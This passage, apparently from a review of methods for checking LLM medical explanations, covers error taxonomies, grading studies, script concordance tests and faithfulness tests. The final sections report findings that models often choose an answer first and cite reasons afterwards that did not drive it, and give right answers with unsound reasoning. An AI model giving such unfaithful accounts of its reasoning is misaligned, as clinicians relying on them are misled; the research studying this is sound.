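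Two doctors may also disagree about the starting probability, which is partly a matter of judgement, as *Subjectivity of pre-test probability value* discusses. The disagreement matters less for judging the links than for judging the diagnosis, because the swollen calf is much stronger evidence than breathlessness whichever doctor is right. The calf raises a starting probability of 5% to 51% and one of 20% to 83%, while breathlessness raises them only to about 6% and 22%.

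Clinicians seldom have exact figures for every finding, and often do not need them. *Likelihood ratios*, an article with examples from glaucoma, describes the calculation as unnecessary when the diagnosis is obvious and most useful when it is in doubt. Without figures, a doctor can still ask how often she sees the finding in patients who turn out to have something else, which happens very often with breathlessness in an emergency department.

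She should also ask this about specific alternative diagnoses. The 2% in the table is an average over everyone without an embolism, and a finding that separates a disease from most alternatives may not separate it from the one that matters. For instance, clubbing favours lung cancer over COPD but not over pulmonary fibrosis.

### Looking for what the explanation leaves out

After checking what the model wrote, the doctor rereads the notes for anything the model did not mention. She finds that the patient has a fever and is coughing up green sputum. Both suggest pneumonia, which the model never considered. By the figures in the table, this combination is five times as common in patients without an embolism as in patients with one.

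Looking for clues that an explanation left out can matter as much as checking its stated links. *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases* classified 928 wrong answers from seven models by cause. GPT-4o had ignored key clues in 73% of its wrong answers and misinterpreted them in 19%, so a doctor who checked only the stated links could have missed most of its errors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had ignored key clues in 39% of its wrong answers and misinterpreted them in 55%.

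Normal and negative results are particularly easy to overlook. Raters in *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models* found five recurring problems in the reasoning behind wrong diagnoses, including missing a specific clue in the case description and neglecting negative evidence, such as a laboratory result that should have excluded a disease.

The decisive finding may also be one that nobody has looked for yet. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 20 difficult blood cancer cases in which they had to request each piece of information. In the last of three rounds, the models obtained only 26% of what was available. Several requested just one or two items before giving a diagnosis, leaving molecular results unexamined. An explanation written at that point might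 contain no false link and omit nothing the model had seen. The doctor should therefore also ask which test could still overturn the diagnosis.

### Asking whether the conclusion survives

The doctor can now put the case back together. She drops the bed rest and the claim about heart failure, keeps the breathlessness and the calf, and adds the fever and sputum:

new odds = 1/9 × 1.14 × 20 × 0.2 ≈ 0.51

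These odds correspond to a probability of about 34%, down from the 72% it would have been without the fever and sputum. The model's conclusion that embolism is the most likely diagnosis is therefore in doubt, because pneumonia may be more likely. But a one-in-three chance of a clot in the lungs is too high to ignore, so she would still investigate it.

Dropping the two failed links did not change the result, because neither had any weight in the calculation. If the calf finding had failed the check against the record, the probability would have fallen to between 2 and 3%, because nearly all the support for embolism comes from that finding. A doctor with only a minute should first check the link the conclusion depends on most.

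Multiplying likelihood ratios assumes that the findings occur independently, both among patients with the disease and among patients without it, but often they do not. Breathlessness and rapid breathing usually occur together, so a model that cites both gives little more evidence than if it cited only one. Long explanations can therefore look stronger than they are.

Even if every link fails, the diagnosis may still be right. But the doctor then has no reason to believe it based on the explanation, so she has to assess the patient without using the explanation.

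### Naming the errors

Someone who reviews hundreds of explanations also needs consistent names for the errors in them. *Cognitive bias in LLM reasoning compromises interpretation of clinical oncology notes* (Kenaston, Ayub and colleagues, 2025) presents a three-tier taxonomy, with each tier more specific than the one above it.

The top tier separates failures of comprehension from failures of reasoning. The middle tier describes the form of the failure, such as a false association or a missing step. The bottom tier has the most specific labels, some of which describe ordinary mistakes, such as misunderstanding the question, inventing a fact or misreading the context of a chart entry. Others, including anchoring and confirmation bias, come from research on physicians' errors.

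The table lists five of the classes as questions a reviewer can ask. The examples of anchoring and confirmation bias are illustrations from *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes*, which uses similar definitions.

| Class | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False association | Does a step wrongly relate or interpret clinical information? | In the constructed case, the model takes a normal heart size to exclude heart failure. |
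| Anchoring bias | Has early information outweighed later findings that contradict it? | A patient with known epilepsy collapses, and the heart tracing shows complete heart block. The model diagnoses a seizure. |
| Confirmation bias | Has the model favoured evidence that fits its first impression and dismissed the rest? | A patient has upper abdominal pain that spreads to the left arm, with vomiting. The model stresses the abdominal pain and vomiting and diagnoses gastritis. |
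| Premature closure | Did the model commit to an answer before it had enough information? | A model diagnoses a blood cancer without requesting the molecular results. |
| Stark omission | Does the reasoning leave out something that plainly matters? | In the constructed case, the model never mentions the fever and green sputum. |

One error can have a label in each tier. In the top tier, the seizure diagnosis is a failure of reasoning. In the middle tier, it is a false association between the collapse and epilepsy. In the bottom tier, it seems to be anchoring on the patient's history. The middle label describes what is wrong with the link, and the bottom label describes a pattern that might explain the error.

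The bottom labels are harder to apply because the same text can fit more than one. *Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability* describes a case in which Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.1 settled on an explanation for a patient's neurological symptoms. When a circulatory finding contradicted that explanation, they attributed the finding to subclavian steal syndrome, in which a narrowed artery near the collarbone diverts blood away from the brain. The study classifies this as anchoring, but explaining away contrary evidence could equally be confirmation bias.

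Definitions also vary between studies. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, define premature closure as answering when it would be safer to ask for clarification, abstain, refuse or refer the matter to someone else. In one test, they deleted the correct option from exam questions and recorded whether the models still chose an answer. A reviewer who reads a single explanation of a patient's case would need a narrower definition.

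It is also unclear how well the taxonomy handles links that are true but weak. "Breathlessness is typical of embolism" is correct, so a reviewer could leave it unlabeled even when the model gives it far too much weight. The error might count as a false association, since that category covers wrongly interpreting information, but only if the reviewer asks how common breathlessness is in patients without embolism.

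Using names from psychology for a model's errors can also mislead. A physician who anchors has fixed on a first impression. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) suggests that a model's anchoring may come from the content and order of the prompt, and warns that a shared label does not show that physicians and models fail on the same cases. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) describes confirmation bias in a model as an answer that follows the user's implied hypothesis too closely. The remedies may therefore differ. Rest may help a tired physician, while a doctor using a model might do better to leave her suspected diagnosis out of the question.

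### What Kenaston and colleagues found in cancer notes

Kenaston and colleagues, a team led from the Mayo Clinic, built the taxonomy from GPT-4's answers to questions about real patients. They took 40 progress notes, 20 on breast cancer and 20 on pancreatic cancer, from a public collection called CORAL and asked the model 15 questions about each. The questions mainly required it to extract and analyse information in the note. GPT-4 wrote out its chain of thought for each answer, and reviewers annotated all 600 responses.

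The researchers then tested the taxonomy on 822 GPT-4 responses about 24 Mayo Clinic patients with prostate cancer, six at each of four stages of the disease. They removed the physician's assessment and plan from each note so that the model could not copy them. The model had to extract information, analyse the case and recommend what to do next. The reviewers looked for the first point where its reasoning went wrong.

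Overall, they found errors in 23.1% of responses, and 85.4% of the errors were failures of reasoning. Multiplying the two gives 19.7%, the share of responses with reasoning errors that the paper reports in its discussion. The abstract puts this share at 23%, which is apparently the figure for errors of every kind.

False associations made up 49.2% of the errors in the breast and pancreatic cancer notes. The total error rate for those notes is uncertain because the November 2025 preprint gives inconsistent figures. It reports 129 erroneous responses out of 600 (21.5%) but also an error rate of 27.4%, and its comparison with automated graders uses 120 out of 603 (about 20%). The newsletter AI-Rx lists the paper as published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026 but repeats only the overall figure of 23%.

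Confirmation bias was the most common specific error when GPT-4 extracted or analysed information, at 31.6%, while anchoring was the most common when it made recommendations. Error rates were higher in advanced disease, where the notes tend to be more complicated and a bad recommendation can do more harm.

Reviewers agreed closely about the errors. The researchers measured this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

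kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was at least 0.85 for every tier of the taxonomy, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. This is a good result for such fine distinctions and suggests that trained reviewers can apply the classes consistently. The labels could still be wrong, since reviewers who follow the same rubric can all repeat its mistakes.

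The study's most important result is how the errors affected the advice. For 487 responses that recommended a course of action, reviewers judged whether the advice agreed with the 2024 guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, which publishes treatment standards widely used in the United States. They also rated the advice's likely effect on the patient from 1 (potentially harmful) to 5 (clinically optimal). Kappa was 0.81 for agreement with the guidelines and 0.85 for the effect on the patient.

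Recommendations with reasoning errors received lower ratings than others (p < 0.0001) and departed from the guidelines more often. Comprehension errors were rare and did little harm. False associations and missing steps accounted for a large fraction of the harmful recommendations. Among the most specific error types, confirmation bias, anchoring and stark omission were most strongly linked to the lowest rating. The apparent risk was greatest in questions about managing the disease and in metastatic cancer that no longer responds to lowering testosterone.

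This is good evidence that unsound reasoning and unsafe advice occur together. It is less clear how much of the unsafe advice was caused by the reasoning, because a difficult case can produce both. The ratings were also expert judgements of simulated advice that was not used to treat any patient.

Kenaston and colleagues also tried to automate the review with Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Working down through the tiers, the three models agreed with the human reviewers on 87 to 95% of the responses without errors, but on only 25 to 35% of those with errors. Asking about each type of error separately raised Claude's agreement on the erroneous responses from 26 to 44%, while the other two models stayed below 30%. The researchers conclude that such models could screen responses for errors but that experts would still have to review the flagged ones.

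GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the researchers tested only one version of it, without worked examples in the prompt. They did not give physicians the same questions, so we can't tell from the 23.1% whether GPT-4 reasoned worse than they would have. Newer models probably make fewer of these errors. Braitsch and colleagues found reasoning errors in only 8.8% of the evaluations they annotated, though their cases and methods differed. Anchoring was still the most frequent cognitive bias.

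## Grading explanations against physicians' reasoning

A doctor can check one explanation step by step against a patient's notes, but measuring how often a model reasons soundly means grading hundreds of explanations. Evaluators usually grade them against a reference, which is reasoning that physicians wrote or approved for the same cases. The reported error rate depends on what the physicians supplied, how much text counts as one unit, and who does the grading.

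### GPT-4V and the image quizzes

In an early example, *Hidden Flaws Behind Expert-Level Accuracy of Multimodal GPT-4 Vision in Medicine* (2024), Jin, Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4V, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images, on 207 picture quizzes from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each quiz shows a photograph or scan with several possible answers, and the journal publishes an explanation of the correct one. The researchers asked the model to describe the image, give the relevant medical knowledge, and explain how it reasoned from these to an answer, each under a separate heading.

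Nine physicians, each from a different specialty, took the quizzes themselves. Then, referring to the journal's explanation, they marked each part of the model's text as correct, partially correct or incorrect.

GPT-4V chose the right answer in 81.6% of the quizzes. The physicians scored 77.8% without outside sources, a difference that could be due to chance, and 95.2% with them. But 35.5% of the model's correct answers had a flaw in at least one part of the explanation. The model misread the image in 27.2% of its correct answers, reasoned badly in 12.4% and got the medical knowledge wrong in 8.9%. These add up to more than 35.5% because some explanations had more than one kind of flaw.

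One of the flawed answers resembles MedGemma's remark about clubbing. GPT-4V picked the right diagnosis but gave no sound reason for excluding Argyll Robertson pupil. In both conditions, the pupils characteristically respond better to a near object than to light, but the causes are very different.

A flaw could be an omission rather than a false step in the reasoning. An image description counted as correct only if it included all the key visual elements, so missing a minor detail could make it "partially correct". Most of the flaws concerned the image, so the figures for reasoning and knowledge are a better guide to how a model might perform on a written case. Jin and colleagues did not grade the physicians' own explanations, and the physicians' reasoning might have had hidden flaws too.

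The physicians who answered more quizzes correctly also found more flaws in the model's explanations, with a rank correlation of 0.92 across the nine specialties. Plausibly, a grader who would have missed the diagnosis also tends to miss the flaw, even when she has the answer. But nine physicians is a small sample, and some specialties may have had quizzes that were harder for the model to explain.

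### Grading a whole explanation

Medical teachers have long graded students' written reasoning, and evaluators of language models have borrowed their scales. Revised-IDEA (R-IDEA) is a ten-point scale for the reasoning in a clinical note. Graders award points for a summary that interprets the case, a differential diagnosis, an explanation of the leading diagnosis and an explanation of the alternatives.

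Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, used R-IDEA to score OpenAI's o1-preview on 20 virtual patients from a teaching collection. The model earned the full ten points on 78 of 80 responses. GPT-4 had earned them on 47 of 80, attending physicians (fully qualified specialists) on 28 of 80, and residents (doctors in specialist training) on 16 of 72. The two physicians who graded o1-preview gave the same score on 79 of the 80 responses.

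These R-IDEA scores are good evidence that o1-preview writes thorough explanations, but weaker evidence that every step in them is true. R-IDEA grades how well reasoning is documented, so a busy physician who considers an alternative and rejects it without writing it down loses points. A model has no need to be brief, so it will get those points by writing the alternative out. And when nearly every response has a perfect score, the scale cannot distinguish an explanation with a small fault from one with none.

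allenlimd, in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, makes a related objection to another experiment in the same paper, which asked how to manage five patients. In that experiment, o1-preview's median score was 89%, against 34% for physicians using conventional resources. The graders added up points across 22 items and subtracted nothing for wrong or unnecessary tests, so a model that listed everything could score well.

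### Grading step by step

An evaluator can get closer to individual links if physicians write out the reasoning for each case. Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models*, did this for MedThink-Bench, a set of 500 difficult questions from existing medical collections. Two physicians independently annotated each question with the steps needed to answer it, and a third settled disagreements. Graders then checked which of the steps appeared in a model's explanation:

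reasoning score = expert steps the explanation covers / expert steps required

In one question, a man who has been in hospital for a week after a stroke develops a fever, a cough with pus and a new shadow on his chest X-ray. The question asks which microbe is the most likely cause. The experts reasoned in three steps that the fever and blood count suggest a bacterial infection, that the timing suggests pneumonia caught in hospital, and that *Staphylococcus aureus* is the most common cause of such pneumonia when it starts early in the stay and the patient is not on a ventilator. Llama-3.3-70B, a Meta model, covered the first two steps but chose *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, so it scored two out of three.

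The score is more informative than simply marking the answer wrong, because it shows where the reasoning went wrong. But it measures only how much of the physicians' reasoning the explanation covers, and ignores false statements. Llama also described the patient's white cell count of 8,900 as slightly elevated, when it is normal, and lost no points. The score also gives the decisive step no more weight than the other two.

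MedGemma-27B had the best reasoning score of the 12 models but answered only 38% of the questions correctly. By the physicians' count, its explanations covered 76% of the expert steps on average. OpenAI's o3 answered 69% correctly but had a lower reasoning score. Zhou and colleagues say this is partly because correct answers and good reasoning do not always occur together. They also suspect that some models had seen the questions and answers in training. Another possible reason is that MedGemma wrote longer explanations, which had more chances to mention each expected step.

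The expert steps can also be faulty. Pneumonia usually counts as early-onset only if it begins within the first four days of a hospital stay, and this patient fell ill after a week, so the step meant to settle the answer may not apply to him. The first step is also weak, because a normal white cell count is little evidence of a bacterial infection. A model could have scored lower for reasoning more carefully than the experts did.

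### A reason for every option

R-IDEA and MedThink-Bench could each have missed MedGemma's false sentence about clubbing, which was about an option the model rejected. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues caught it because they graded the model's reason for each option separately.

The researchers used the exam that Spanish medical graduates take for specialist training posts. Physicians comment on many of its questions on the website CasiMedicos, and some discuss the wrong options one by one. The researchers found 123 questions with commentary on at least two options and kept the 108 on which the physician agreed with the official answer. They gave these to four open models, which a hospital could run on its own hardware. For each option, the model had to say whether to mark it and give a one-sentence clinical reason.

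A fifth model, Llama-3.3-70B, judged each reason using the question, the correct answer and the physician's comment on the option. It labelled the reason "same" if it matched the physician's key point, "valid" if it was different but correct and sufficient, and "wrong" otherwise. "Wrong" reasons included those that were false, unsupported, irrelevant, too vague or in favour of the wrong verdict. The main result is the share of correct answers in which the model being tested rejected at least one distractor for a "wrong" reason.

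| Model | Accuracy, answer only | Accuracy, with reasons | Correct answers graded | Correct answers with an unsound reason (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 60% | 56% | 60 | 38% (27–51%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 77% | 73% | 79 | 19% (12–29%) |
| MedGemma-27B | 71% | 67% | 72 | 15% (9–25%) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 77% | 62% | 67 | 13% (7–24%) |

Qwen3-8B, the smallest model, did clearly worse than the two Gemma models. The other differences could be due to chance.

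One of its errors concerned a 70-year-old with a week of worsening back pain, a slight fever and a normal X-ray. Qwen3-8B correctly chose a spinal infection, to be confirmed with an MRI scan. But it gave a wrong reason for rejecting ankylosing hyperostosis, a bony overgrowth along the spine. It stated that an X-ray is not enough to diagnose the condition, though doctors do diagnose it that way. The physician had rejected it because it would have been visible on this patient's X-ray.

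The models were not noticeably less confident when their reasons were unsound. The researchers measured confidence as the probability a model assigned to its chosen option when it gave only an answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, average confidence ranged from 0.004 lower to 0.020 higher for answers with unsound reasons than for the others. Only Qwen3-14B showed a difference that chance would not easily explain, and it was slightly more confident when its reasons were unsound. The confidence that models stated in words did not distinguish the two groups either. There was little room for a difference, since the models' average confidence across the full examinations was between 0.91 and 0.99.

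Additional medical training made no detectable difference. MedGemma-27B is Gemma-3-27B with that training, and their rates were 15% and 13% (p = 0.81). With only about 70 correct answers from each model, though, the study could easily have missed a true difference of ten percentage points in either direction.

Asking for reasons also lowered accuracy, by four or five points in three of the models and by 15 in Gemma-3-27B. A model may therefore behave differently when it is asked to explain its answers than it did when its headline score was measured. The drop also makes the models harder to compare. Gemma's low rate of unsound reasons covers only the questions it still got right, and the ones it lost may have been those where its reasoning was weakest.

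No physician has checked the judge's grading, and the researchers found at least one mistake. In the diabetic kidney case, Gemma rejected the statement that heavy protein loss was unlikely and gave the same reason as the physician, but the judge labelled that reason "wrong". It made the same mistake with two of the other models. The judge apparently misinterpreted reasons that negate a negative statement.

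Correcting this mistake would lower a model's rate by less than two percentage points, but there may be others like it. The judge could also have accepted false reasons as correct, which would make the true rates higher. The 13 to 38% is therefore a provisional estimate for fairly small models, which answered in Spanish with any extended thinking mode switched off. It shows that unsound reasons behind right answers are not rare in such models, but it does not cover the strongest commercial ones.

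### When a valid reason is not the physician's

In the Spanish study, the models also often gave good reasons that differed from the physician's. Depending on the model, the judge labelled 14 to 18% of the reasons for rejecting distractors "same" and 64 to 74% "valid". A grader who accepted only the physician's own reason would have failed more than four out of five, even though most of those were valid.

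This is to be expected, because a condition can fit a patient poorly in several ways. A physician might reject pulmonary fibrosis because the clubbing came on suddenly, while a model might reject it because the scan shows no scarring. Both reasons would be sound if the scan was clear. Jiang and colleagues therefore want graders to credit any clinically valid line of reasoning that covers the required decisions, but they have not yet tested whether graders can apply their rubric consistently.

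Accepting other lines of reasoning makes grading much harder. A grader can compare a reason with a reference without knowing much medicine, but to accept a reason that isn't in the reference, she has to know for herself that it is true. Most of the verdicts in the Spanish study were of this second kind, so they depended on the medical knowledge of a judge that nobody had validated.

### Asking how far a finding should shift belief

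An explanation rarely states how much weight the model gave each finding. In script concordance testing, an established method in medical education, examinees state that weight directly. *Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) says the method tests how examinees interpret data in ambiguous situations.

Each item gives a short case and a hypothesis, such as pulmonary embolism in a woman who is short of breath, and then adds a finding, such as a swollen calf. The examinee answers on a five-point scale from −2 (the hypothesis is now much less likely) through 0 (no change) to +2 (much more likely). This tests a symptom–condition link almost in isolation. In effect, the examinee judges whether the finding's likelihood ratio is above, below or close to 1.

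A panel of experienced physicians answers the same items, and its answers are the reference. In the usual scoring method, an answer earns partial credit if some of the panel chose it:

credit = panel members who chose this answer / panel members who chose the most popular answer

If six of ten panel members choose +1, three choose +2 and one chooses 0, an examinee gets full credit for +1, half for +2 and a sixth for 0. The method allows for disagreement among physicians without treating every answer as equally good.

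Liam McCoy, a neurology resident at the University of Alberta, and his colleagues turned this into a test for language models in 2025. Their preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, describes 750 items from ten collections in several countries. Nine of the collections were previously unreleased, so the models were less likely to have been trained on them. The researchers compared the models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians.

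The published version covers ten models. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* lists the scores of five: 67.8% for o3, 63.9% for GPT-4o, 58.2% for o1-preview, 55.5% for DeepSeek R1 and 52.1% for a preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These are much lower than the scores models usually get on multiple-choice examinations. The models matched or outperformed students on several of the tests, but they did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians.

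Models trained to reason at length chose −2 and +2 too often and seldom recognised irrelevant findings. In an interview for The Gateway's *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds*, McCoy said that about 30% of the items added a finding that should not have changed the diagnosis, and that the models treated it as significant about 90% of the time. Treating breathlessness as strong evidence of embolism would be a similar error.

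The models in that study are now old. *ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested somewhat newer ones, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on similar questions that emergency physicians wrote from real patients' notes. It used 787 items across 194 cases and presented each case's findings one after another, as they would arrive in practice. Two physicians answered each item and a third resolved their disagreements, so the reference is a consensus rather than the spread of answers from a large panel.

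Mehandru and colleagues scored the models with a weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. When the physicians answered +2, the penalty for answering +1 is a quarter of the penalty for answering −2. The eight models scored between 0.54 and 0.69, with GPT-5.2 at 0.68. Its "thinking" version, which reasons at length before answering, did no better.

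The newer models also differed in how readily they revised their judgments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking gave a non-zero answer 737 times, while GPT-5.2 did so 354 times. Overreacting to findings therefore seems to be more a trait of particular models than of all models. In a new example of a right answer with wrong reasoning, GPT-5.2's thinking version reached the correct final diagnosis after misjudging some of the findings.

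When the researchers gave the models a physician's explanation of what each new finding meant, GPT-5.2's kappa rose from 0.68 to 0.80. The explanations added no new facts about the patient, so the researchers suggest that the models had trouble updating their beliefs and did not merely lack medical knowledge. They acknowledge that an explanation may help just by pointing to the relevant disease.

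Script concordance items test whether a model weighs a finding as physicians do, which is close to what a clinician wants to know. But the model answers with a number and its explanation isn't graded, so it could give the right number and justify it with a false claim.

### True statements that do not support the conclusion

An explanation can also fail even when each of its medical claims is true. Strasser, Anschuetz and colleagues call this a "reasoning error despite factual accuracy" in *Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Multilingual Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026). They gave five models 114 practice questions for the Swiss licensing examination in German, French and Italian. They then asked the two best, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, to explain their wrong answers. Two doctors and a final-year medical student classified the errors.

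In one question, a boy has cut the palm side of his index finger and can no longer bend either of its two outer joints. Claude correctly explained that the superficial flexor tendon bends the middle joint and the deep flexor tendon bends the end joint. It also stated that both must be impaired. It then answered that only the deep tendon was cut, and added that this alone would not fully explain the boy's symptoms.

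With English instructions, 9 of Claude's 13 wrong answers and 5 of GPT-4o's 12 contained an error of this kind. With German instructions, the figures were 5 of 8 and 3 of 11. These numbers are small. The researchers examined only wrong answers, so the figures do not measure how often the same kind of error occurs in the reasoning behind correct answers.

The class is useful because some grading methods would miss it. Someone checking the anatomy in Claude's explanation sentence by sentence would find nothing wrong until the end, and the explanation could get full marks if graded on coverage.

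Strasser and colleagues distinguish this from misweighing, where a model gives too much importance to one piece of information. In one case, a 20-year-old man had fever, swollen lymph nodes, an enlarged spleen and low blood counts a few weeks after a trip to the tropics. GPT-4o diagnosed dengue fever, a tropical disease, largely because of the trip. The expected answer was a recent HIV infection, and the reviewers judged that the symptoms and their timing were not specific to dengue.

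### What counts as one error

The same explanations can have very different error rates depending on whether one counts individual reasons or whole answers. In the Spanish study, the judge labelled between 11 and 21% of the individual reasons for rejecting distractors "wrong". Between 13 and 38% of correct answers counted as unsound, because a single bad reason was enough.

If errors occur independently, the relationship is:

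share of answers with an error = 1 − (1 − error rate per reason)^(number of reasons)

If each reason has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, 27% of answers with three reasons and 65% of answers with ten would contain at least one error. A model that gives longer explanations can therefore look less reliable than a terse one, even if each of its statements is just as likely to be true. Errors in the same explanation probably tend to occur together, which would make the real increase smaller.

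Scales with several levels give partial credit to flawed explanations. On the validity scale proposed by Jiang and colleagues, an explanation gets three points out of five if it is mostly defensible but contains one or two questionable inferences that do not alter the main conclusion. MedGemma's answer about lung cancer would probably get a three on this scale, whereas the Spanish study counts it as a failure.

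Whether to count an error about a rejected diagnosis depends on who will use the explanation. A doctor who only wants to know whether to trust the final diagnosis may reasonably ignore the error, but a student who will remember it should not. A published error rate means little unless the evaluator states what she counted as an error and how many chances for error each answer contained.

### How closely graders agree

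Physicians are the obvious people to grade explanations, but they are slow. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, physicians took about 62 hours on average to grade one model's explanations of the 500 questions, while a model judge took about five. When the judge had the physicians' reasoning steps as a reference, its scores correlated with the physicians' scores at 0.68 to 0.87. Without the steps, the correlation fell to between 0.01 and 0.27. The judge's agreement with physicians therefore depended mostly on having their reference.

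Researchers often report the percentage of cases on which two graders agree, but this can overstate their consistency when one mark is very common. In the study by Brodeur and colleagues, two physicians judged whether o1-preview had chosen helpful tests. They agreed on 87% of the cases, but nearly all the test plans got the top mark, so chance alone would have produced agreement on about 82%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.26.

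Agreement also varies with the task. When Jin and colleagues had a second physician grade 34 of the image quizzes, kappa was 0.70 for the model's reasoning, 0.56 for its medical knowledge and 0.47 for its reading of the image. Kenaston and colleagues reported at least 0.85 for cancer notes, perhaps because their reviewers worked from a detailed taxonomy.

Emergency cases were harder to grade consistently. The two physicians in *ER-Reason* gave the same score on the five-point scale only 53% of the time, and two physicians who graded lists of possible diagnoses for Brodeur and colleagues gave the same score 54% of the time. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a second panel of human experts rescored 30 cases, and its agreement with the first panel was between 0.11 and 0.41, depending on the measure and on what the panels were scoring.

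If two physicians differ this much, a model that differs from one of them has not necessarily made a mistake. The fairest comparison is with a second physician. Mehandru and colleagues made this comparison for the final ranking of possible diagnoses. The two physicians' rankings correlated at 0.77, while the best model's correlation with the consensus was 0.63. Ordinary disagreement among physicians therefore does not fully explain the models' shortfall on that task.

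The official answer may itself be disputed. In the Spanish study, the physician who wrote the commentary disagreed with the examination's answer key on 15 of the 123 questions. Strasser and colleagues judged that three of the 20 questions their models got wrong were ambiguous. One was about which additional vaccination a four-year-old with eczema needs, and the answer key gave varicella (chickenpox). GPT-4o's response was that Swiss children should already have had that vaccine in infancy. This is now correct, because the vaccination schedule changed after the question was written. The model then recommended a flu vaccine, partly on the grounds that it would reduce bacterial skin infections, a claim the reviewers rejected. A grader with only the answer key would have marked the true statement about varicella as the mistake and could easily have missed the false claim about the flu vaccine.

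## Testing whether the stated findings drove the answer

Grading can show whether an explanation is sound, but not whether it is faithful. To test faithfulness, researchers change the question and see whether the model's answer changes. They may delete a finding that the model cited, plant a hint, or replace the correct option with "none of the other answers". Most of these experiments use MedQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions in the style of the United States medical licensing examination.

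### Deleting a cited finding

The case of the newborn with suspected DiGeorge syndrome comes from an experiment in which Bolla and colleagues gave 150 MedQA questions to six models. The models answered each question and listed up to five clinical concepts behind their answer. The researchers then deleted the explicit mention of one concept at a time and asked the question again.

The result is the causal faithfulness score:

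causal faithfulness score = cited concepts whose removal changes the answer / all cited concepts

In the newborn's case, GPT-4o-mini cited five concepts: her facial features, her heart defect, her mother's substance use, DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism (underactive parathyroid glands). Deleting any one of the heart defect, DiGeorge syndrome or hypoparathyroidism changed the answer, so the score was 3/5, or 0.60.

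This score is probably too high. DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism are conclusions rather than findings. The paper's summary of the case mentions neither, except that the correct option is a low level of parathyroid hormone, so it is unclear what the researchers deleted to test them. If only facts about the baby and her mother counted, the score would be 1/3.

Across all six models, removing a cited concept changed the answer 23.3% of the time (19.2% for symptoms and 31.8% for anatomical findings such as the heart defect). The average score was lower for correct answers (0.212) than for incorrect ones (0.398). It was also lower on easy questions, those that most of the models got right. For instance, MiniMax-M2.5 scored 0.035 on easy questions and 0.382 on hard ones, though only 23 questions counted as hard.

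In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using 100 MedQA questions. Each model gave up to five reasoning steps and quoted the words in the question that supported each step. The researchers then replaced these quotations in the question with "REDACTED", one at a time, and asked again. Only 10 to 12% of the replacements changed the answer, depending on the model.

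Both teams take their low figures as a sign that models often choose an answer first and find reasons for it afterwards. Bolla and colleagues add that the correct answers may come from shortcuts, which would explain why correct answers score worse than incorrect ones.

### Why a sound reasoner can score zero

This interpretation assumes that if a finding influenced the answer, the answer will change without it. A constructed example shows that this is false. Suppose a patient has either disease A or disease B, and the two are equally likely at first. She has three independent findings, each five times as common in A as in B. The odds in favour of A are:

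1 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 to 1

If a researcher deletes one of the three findings, the odds still favor A by 25 to 1, a probability of 96%, so a careful physician would diagnose A either way. She used all three findings and weighed them correctly, so her explanation is faithful if it cites all three. But her causal faithfulness score is zero because deleting the finding does not change her diagnosis.

Suppose a second patient has two of those findings and a third that is ten times as common in B as in A. The odds in favour of A are only 2.5 to 1. The same physician diagnoses A and cites the two findings that support it. Deleting either one changes the odds to 2 to 1 in favour of B, so her score is 1.

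| Patient | Odds for A with all findings | Odds for A without one cited finding | Does the answer change? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three findings favour A | 125 to 1 | 25 to 1 | No | 0 |
| Two favour A, one favours B | 2.5 to 1 | 1 to 2 | Yes | 1 |

The physician reasoned equally well about both patients. The score differs because the first diagnosis had evidence to spare.

This could explain why correct answers and easy questions scored lower. Models should find a question easy when several findings point to the same disease, and then no single finding is essential. They should make more mistakes when the evidence seems nearly balanced, and then losing one finding can change the answer. Symptoms may score low for a similar reason, since a case tends to include several symptoms of the same disease. Bolla and colleagues list redundant clues among the limitations of their test.

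One of Afolabi and colleagues' examples contains an even simpler redundancy. A six-month-old boy has recurrent bacterial infections, pale skin, silver hair and abnormal white blood cells, which together suggest Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited immune disorder. The researchers redacted "recurrent bacterial infections", but the model lost almost no information because the next sentence still mentioned that he had been in hospital several times for his bacterial infections. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* makes the general point that redacting one step cannot distinguish an unnecessary step from one that repeats something still in the text.

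Philosophers call this problem overdetermination. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024), which discusses it for neural networks, gives the example of two rocks that hit a bottle at the same time, each hard enough to break it. The bottle would still break if either rock were taken away, although the rocks did break it. To be sure of finding such causes, a researcher has to remove the cited findings in every combination. For five findings, that means 31 deletions instead of the five in the usual test, and a case without most of its findings may no longer make sense.

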